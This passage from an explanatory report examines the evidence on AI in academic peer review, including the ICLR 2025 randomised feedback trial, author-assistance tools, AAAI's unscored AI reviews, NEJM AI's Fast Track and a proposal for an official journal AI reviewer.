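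The ICML survey provides only limited evidence. Among reviewers who had used a model, 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, 76.2% thought it had improved their reviews, and 57.2% felt more confident in their evaluations. However, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and an earlier study of computer science reviewers found no correlation between their confidence and the quality of their reviews. Reviewers could have felt more confident because a model had resolved a real doubt, or because it had made a weak opinion sound convincing. One respondent admitted that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

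Relying on AI may erode reviewing skill, though this has not yet been shown. The worry is reasonable because people learn to review by doing it. PhD students were the largest group in the ICML survey, at 37% of respondents, and some respondents named learning about a subfield or writing better reviews as a goal of reviewing. A student who always starts from a model's list of weaknesses may never learn to find them alone. But a student who asks a model to explain an unfamiliar proof may learn more than one who skips the proof. To settle this, researchers would need to follow reviewers for several years and test how well they review without help.

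NeurIPS is collecting better evidence on over-reliance in its 2026 experiment, which randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to no AI help, open-ended help from the conference's own model, or help with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition applied, and the system logs all messages between the reviewer and the model. Researchers could use the logs to measure how often a reviewer's criticism first appeared in the model's answer, which surveys and detectors can't show.

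## Which uses of AI in peer review are best supported?

Giving reviewers feedback on their own reviews is the best-tested official use of AI in peer review, because a large randomised trial has evaluated it. Private comments to authors before they submit carry the least risk, but most of the evidence that these comments improve papers comes from the authors themselves. Letting a model's opinion count towards the decision has the weakest support, and mistakes there also harm authors the most.

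| Use | What a mistake by the AI can do | Who could notice it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback to reviewers | Waste a reviewer's time or add a pointless request | The reviewer | A randomised trial |
| Private comments to authors | Waste the authors' time | The authors | Authors' own reports |
| An extra, labelled review with no score | Waste authors' time or mislead a human reviewer | Authors, reviewers and area chairs | Surveys and planted errors |
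| An opinion that counts towards the decision | Help to reject a good paper or accept a bad one | The editor | Comparisons with human reviews and past decisions |

### The ICLR 2025 feedback trial

The figures here come from *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, the 2025 preprint in which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the trial. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review*.

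The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Before reviewing began, the team randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews sent to a feedback program. This selected 22,467 reviews and left 22,364 as controls. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the program read it alongside the paper and looked for three problems: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The program was meant to improve the reviewer's existing points rather than add new ones. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

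The program made five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two wrote feedback separately, a third merged the results, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Four automatic tests then checked that the feedback made a constructive suggestion, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the program started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing, which happened with 829 reviews. The program found nothing to improve in another 2,692. The other 18,946 reviews typically received three or four comments each, and the feedback cost about 50 cents per review.

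None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was true. For that, the tool relied on the fourth call and on a rule that it could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. As a result, it rarely pointed one out, and the vast majority of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific. This made the tool safer, but it would often fail to tell reviewers that they had misread the paper.

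Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, the source of the widely quoted 27%. But 9.4% of the control group also made revisions, so the feedback probably accounts for about 17 percentage points, or one recipient in six. The table compares everyone selected for feedback with the controls, whether or not they revised:

| Outcome | Selected for feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
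| Words added to the review before the rebuttal | 21 | 7 |
| Length of the authors' rebuttal, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Length of the reviewer's replies, in words | 116 | 110 |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. (For acceptance, the comparison is between papers with at least one selected review and papers with none.)

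Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, the team drew these reviews from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, whereas reviewers as a whole adopted about 18%. The result therefore shows how feedback can improve reviews when reviewers adopt most of it, but doesn't measure the average effect of sending it out across a conference. The revised reviews were probably also longer, and the NeurIPS padding experiment showed that length alone can raise ratings.

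Three of the published examples show how mixed the effects could be. One reviewer had objected that some theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the feedback, the reviewer made the comment much better by citing earlier work that avoids the assumption and naming the appendix where the authors could find an example. Another had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of models. The feedback cited a table with results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The authors no longer had to explain where the table was, but they now had to respond to a request for a new experiment. A third reviewer, who had complained that a paper covered only image classification, copied two questions from the feedback word for word, although the tool was meant to leave the criticism to the reviewer.

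Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals as a sign that authors were more engaged and could address the reviewers' concerns better. Authors may also have written more because they had more to answer. The trial didn't measure whether papers improved, so either explanation could be right. It did show that a conference can make some reviews more specific at low cost, without detectably changing how many papers it accepts.

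Reviewers were lukewarm about the feedback. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 people who had received it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, they rated both its relevance and their willingness to use such a tool again at 4.5. Their ratings of how actionable (4.2) and constructive (3.9) it was did not differ significantly from neutral. Some who hadn't revised their reviews found the suggestions redundant or thought they concerned only wording, and one blamed their own laziness. There was no sign that the feedback made reviewers feel less responsible for their reviews.

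In this survey, 57% said they had revised their reviews, twice the rate in the trial, so the respondents were probably more receptive than most recipients of the feedback. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. With only 51 respondents, this is weak evidence, but it would make sense if feedback on how to write a comment mainly helps beginners.

### Training reviewers

Yun, Kwon and colleagues build on this idea in their January 2026 proposal, *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*. They argue that conferences have responded to growth by recruiting junior reviewers without teaching them to review, and that generating reviews automatically does nothing to fix this.

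Their proposed course has three stages. Beginners first look at good and bad reviews and answer questions about them, such as whether a review is fair. They then repair drafts that contain deliberate flaws, while a model prompts them to be more precise. Finally, they review a whole paper and receive a report on their strengths and mistakes, such as overlooking a figure. The course is voluntary, and those who finish get a certificate. Once they start reviewing real papers, a second system gives them feedback much like ICLR's. Area chairs can also see this feedback.

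Yun and colleagues discuss the objection that beginners might accept the model's advice uncritically and never learn to think for themselves. They reply that the model only suggests corrections, which reviewers can refuse. This is not fully convincing, because beginners are the least able to recognise bad advice. A mistake in a practice review harms no author, but a bad habit learned there could affect every later review that person writes. If one model trained thousands of reviewers, they might all learn to overlook the same things. The proposal to have area chairs check the feedback would help, though it adds work for people already short of time. Nobody has tested the course yet.

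### Help for authors before submission

Early tools for authors had modest aims. In 2024, NeurIPS tested a checklist assistant based on a language model. Chen and colleagues describe it as helping authors check that their papers met the submission requirements. If such a tool gives a wrong answer, the author can compare it with the paper and the rules.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool goes much further, because it comments on the research itself. ICML offered it to authors from 14 to 26 January 2026, ahead of that year's deadline and before ICLR used it. The tool splits a paper into sections and comments on each, and took about 30 minutes per paper on average. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that it processed about 4,500 papers and that 869 authors answered a survey. Of these, 73.3% rated the feedback "very" or "mostly"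 helpful and 92.1% said they would use the tool again.

Two other results are better evidence of whether papers improved. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said that the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said that the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. The first result is more persuasive because authors who spend over an hour fixing a gap have presumably confirmed that it was real. Running new experiments shows only that authors took the advice, and some may have done so just in case a reviewer asked.

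Google researchers and ICML's programme chairs wrote the retrospective, and they had an interest in the programme's success. There was roughly one response for every five papers, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these problems authors would have found anyway with help from a colleague or an ordinary chatbot. Other public tools also have little independent evidence behind them. For example, the high precision reported for CMU Paper Reviewer is based on a model's judgements.

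Even so, this use needs less evidence than the others because authors know their own work, can check each comment against it, and lose only time if they follow a bad one. But if an author lets a model rewrite the paper unsupervised, invented results can end up in the submission.

### An additional review without a score

AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* explains how the organisers limited the official AI reviews in 2026. They wanted the AI review to be factual and left subjective judgement to the human reviewers, so it contained no score or recommendation. It also did not replace any human reviewers, so if it missed a fatal flaw, the paper still had at least as many human reviewers as it would have had otherwise.

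Leaving out the score was sensible because scores can change sharply between versions of the same model, and authors can rebut a mistaken comment more easily than a number.

Authors could write a rebuttal to the AI review as they would to a human review. The model didn't process the rebuttal or revise its review, but the human reviewers could consider the rebuttal in their discussion. Authors could also report serious problems in a field visible only to senior committee members, who were responsible for removing harmful content. This arrangement relies on people having time to read both the AI review and the rebuttal. If a human reviewer accepts a false criticism and ignores the rebuttal, the AI review has influenced the decision even without a score.

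For AAAI's 2027 conference, reviewers submit their own reviews before they can see the AI one, which reduces this risk. Respondents to the 2026 survey mostly found the AI reviews useful, but there is no evidence on whether they led to better decisions.

More evidence may come from EMNLP. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (May 2026), a notice for people invited to take a survey, describes a study of how useful and accurate AI reviews are but contains no results. Its title mentions only AI reviews, unlike the title of the notice for AAAI's survey, so the study may compare AI reviewers with one another rather than with people.

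### AI opinions in editorial decisions

*NEJM AI*, a journal from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, has gone further with its "Fast Track". According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account of the field, the journal aims to decide within seven days using three opinions, one each from an associate editor, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Scalene (2025), a newsletter about peer review, adds that the service is for selected papers and that the journal has published the prompts and the models' responses. The newsletter also praises the editors for comparing the models with human experts, but doesn't give the results.

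Seven days is a big improvement for authors used to waiting months. But neither account mentions outside reviewers, so the associate editor may be the only specialist who reads the paper closely. That person has to notice when a model is wrong, including when both models make the same mistake and their agreement looks like confirmation. In *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, Kohane, the journal's editor-in-chief, expects AI use in reviewing to accelerate rapidly and AI reviews to become better than many human ones.

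King and Worthington see similar opportunities in their finding that AI reviews outscored those of well-paid experts. They suggest that journals could publish faster, make exchanges between authors and reviewers less adversarial, and improve the experience of everyone involved. They also warn of "concerning downsides", citing earlier research on risks that include a failure to reward novelty, bias in favour of famous authors and institutions, breaches of confidentiality and unclear responsibility for errors. Better reviews don't remove these risks, since a journal could receive excellent advice on every paper and still come to favour the same kind of work.

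*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026), published in *Management Science*, proposes that a journal run its own AI reviewer on every submission. The AI review would not recommend acceptance or rejection. Authors would answer its criticisms in a short document or withdraw the paper. Human reviewers would then receive the paper, the AI review and the authors' answer, and should spend less time on routine checks.

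Bhargava and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that this can work even if the AI is a worse judge than a person. They treat each review as an estimate of a paper's quality and measure its error by the variance, so lower is better. In their example, a reviewer with unlimited time has a precision of 1, and one with a normal amount of time has 0.7. The error of three independent reviewers together is:

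1 ÷ (3 × 0.7) = 0.476

Now suppose that the journal drops one reviewer and gives the other two 50% more time each, which raises their precision to 0.836. Both also read an AI review with an error of 2, worse than the 1.43 of a single human reviewer, and give it a weight of 20% in their own verdicts. The error becomes:

0.2² × 2 + 0.8² ÷ (2 × 0.836) = 0.463

That is slightly better than three people without AI, for the same total human effort. But the advantage depends on how much weight the reviewers give the AI. At 40%, the same formula would give 0.535, which is worse than having no AI. Both reviewers pass the same AI error on to the editor, so adding more reviewers can't average it out.

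The example also doesn't show that dropping a reviewer is a good idea. If the journal kept all three at their usual pace and showed them the AI review, the error would fall to 0.385. The gain in accuracy comes from adding an opinion, and dropping the third reviewer gives up some of it. A better reason to use two reviewers is that a journal might not be able to find a third. The model also assumes that AI reviews are as likely to be too generous as too harsh. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out systematic bias, which several studies of AI scores have found.

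Reviewers may well rely on the AI too much. Bhargava and colleagues cite experiments by Liel and Zalmanson in which people adopted wrong AI recommendations on tasks they could do perfectly alone, partly because they felt uncomfortable contradicting a system that an institution had endorsed. A journal's official AI review would have the same kind of endorsement. The effect was weaker when people thought their decisions had serious consequences, so reviewers may be more careful than the participants were. Bhargava and colleagues suggest testing for overreliance by withholding the AI review from a random group of reviewers.

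AAAI's order avoids most of this problem, since reviewers commit to an opinion before they read the AI's. But it can't save them time on routine checks, and saving that time is the main purpose of the *Management Science* proposal. Bhargava and colleagues mention the compromise of not showing the AI review to one of a paper's reviewers.

Their best argument is that an official AI review lets editors and authors see which criticisms came from a model and judge them accordingly. When a reviewer secretly copies a model's criticism, as already happens, neither the editor nor the authors know where it came from. The team hopes an official review would also make reviewers less likely to use their own chatbots, but it is unknown whether it would.

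### Dividing the work between people and AI

The argument for wider use starts with the problems of human review, which is slow, inconsistent and short of qualified reviewers. *Management Science* received 5,735 submissions in 2025, 22% more than in 2024. Delays can grow much faster than submissions. In the model used by Bhargava and colleagues, a journal that can handle 100 papers a month takes twice as long to respond when it receives 95 a month as when it receives 90. An AI review can cost less than a dollar, so a journal that refuses to use AI reviews should be able to explain why its authors are better off waiting.

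Supporters of human judgement point out that reviewing does more than produce reports. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, call the existing system slow, costly and biased, but add that it helps reviewers keep up with their field and influence its direction, teaches junior scientists how to evaluate research, and is central to creating a scientific community. A model could write better reviews than people do without providing any of these benefits.

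Most proposals therefore use AI for technical checks and leave judging merit to people. Domingo would limit AI to verifying papers and making review more efficient, and would pay human experts to assess scientific merit, ethics and research that challenges a field's assumptions. Paying reviewers might make them easier to find. In *Peer Review 2027*, Munger says reviewing is where it is most important to insist on human involvement, but encourages journals to try language models for concrete tasks such as checking whether an analysis can be reproduced.

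When AI is used for concrete tasks, a person can quickly confirm the result. For example, IOP Publishing built an AI tool that looks for copied reviews. *AI in peer review* reports that, among about 500,000 reviews from 2020 to 2025, the tool found 89 exact duplicates and more than 750 that shared at least 80% of their text with another review. An editor can verify each case by reading the two reviews side by side.

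The same research scan describes a plan by Pilatti and colleagues for cases where AI does contribute to the criticism. Reviewers would use only tools controlled by the journal, disclose which tasks the AI did, and tie each substantive criticism to a section of the paper. The journal would first remove anything in the manuscript designed to manipulate the model. These rules make mistakes easier to trace, but they don't ensure that the criticisms are important.

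It is also hard to keep checks and judgement apart. Bhargava and colleagues note that a paper's clarity affects how reviewers see its contribution, so they treat the division as a matter of emphasis. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that preregistering a study or testing how sensitive its results are can be a good habit, but that when such checks become universal requirements, authors put more effort into looking rigorous and less into better theory or exploratory work. This could happen even if AI were used only to show human reviewers which checks a paper had passed.
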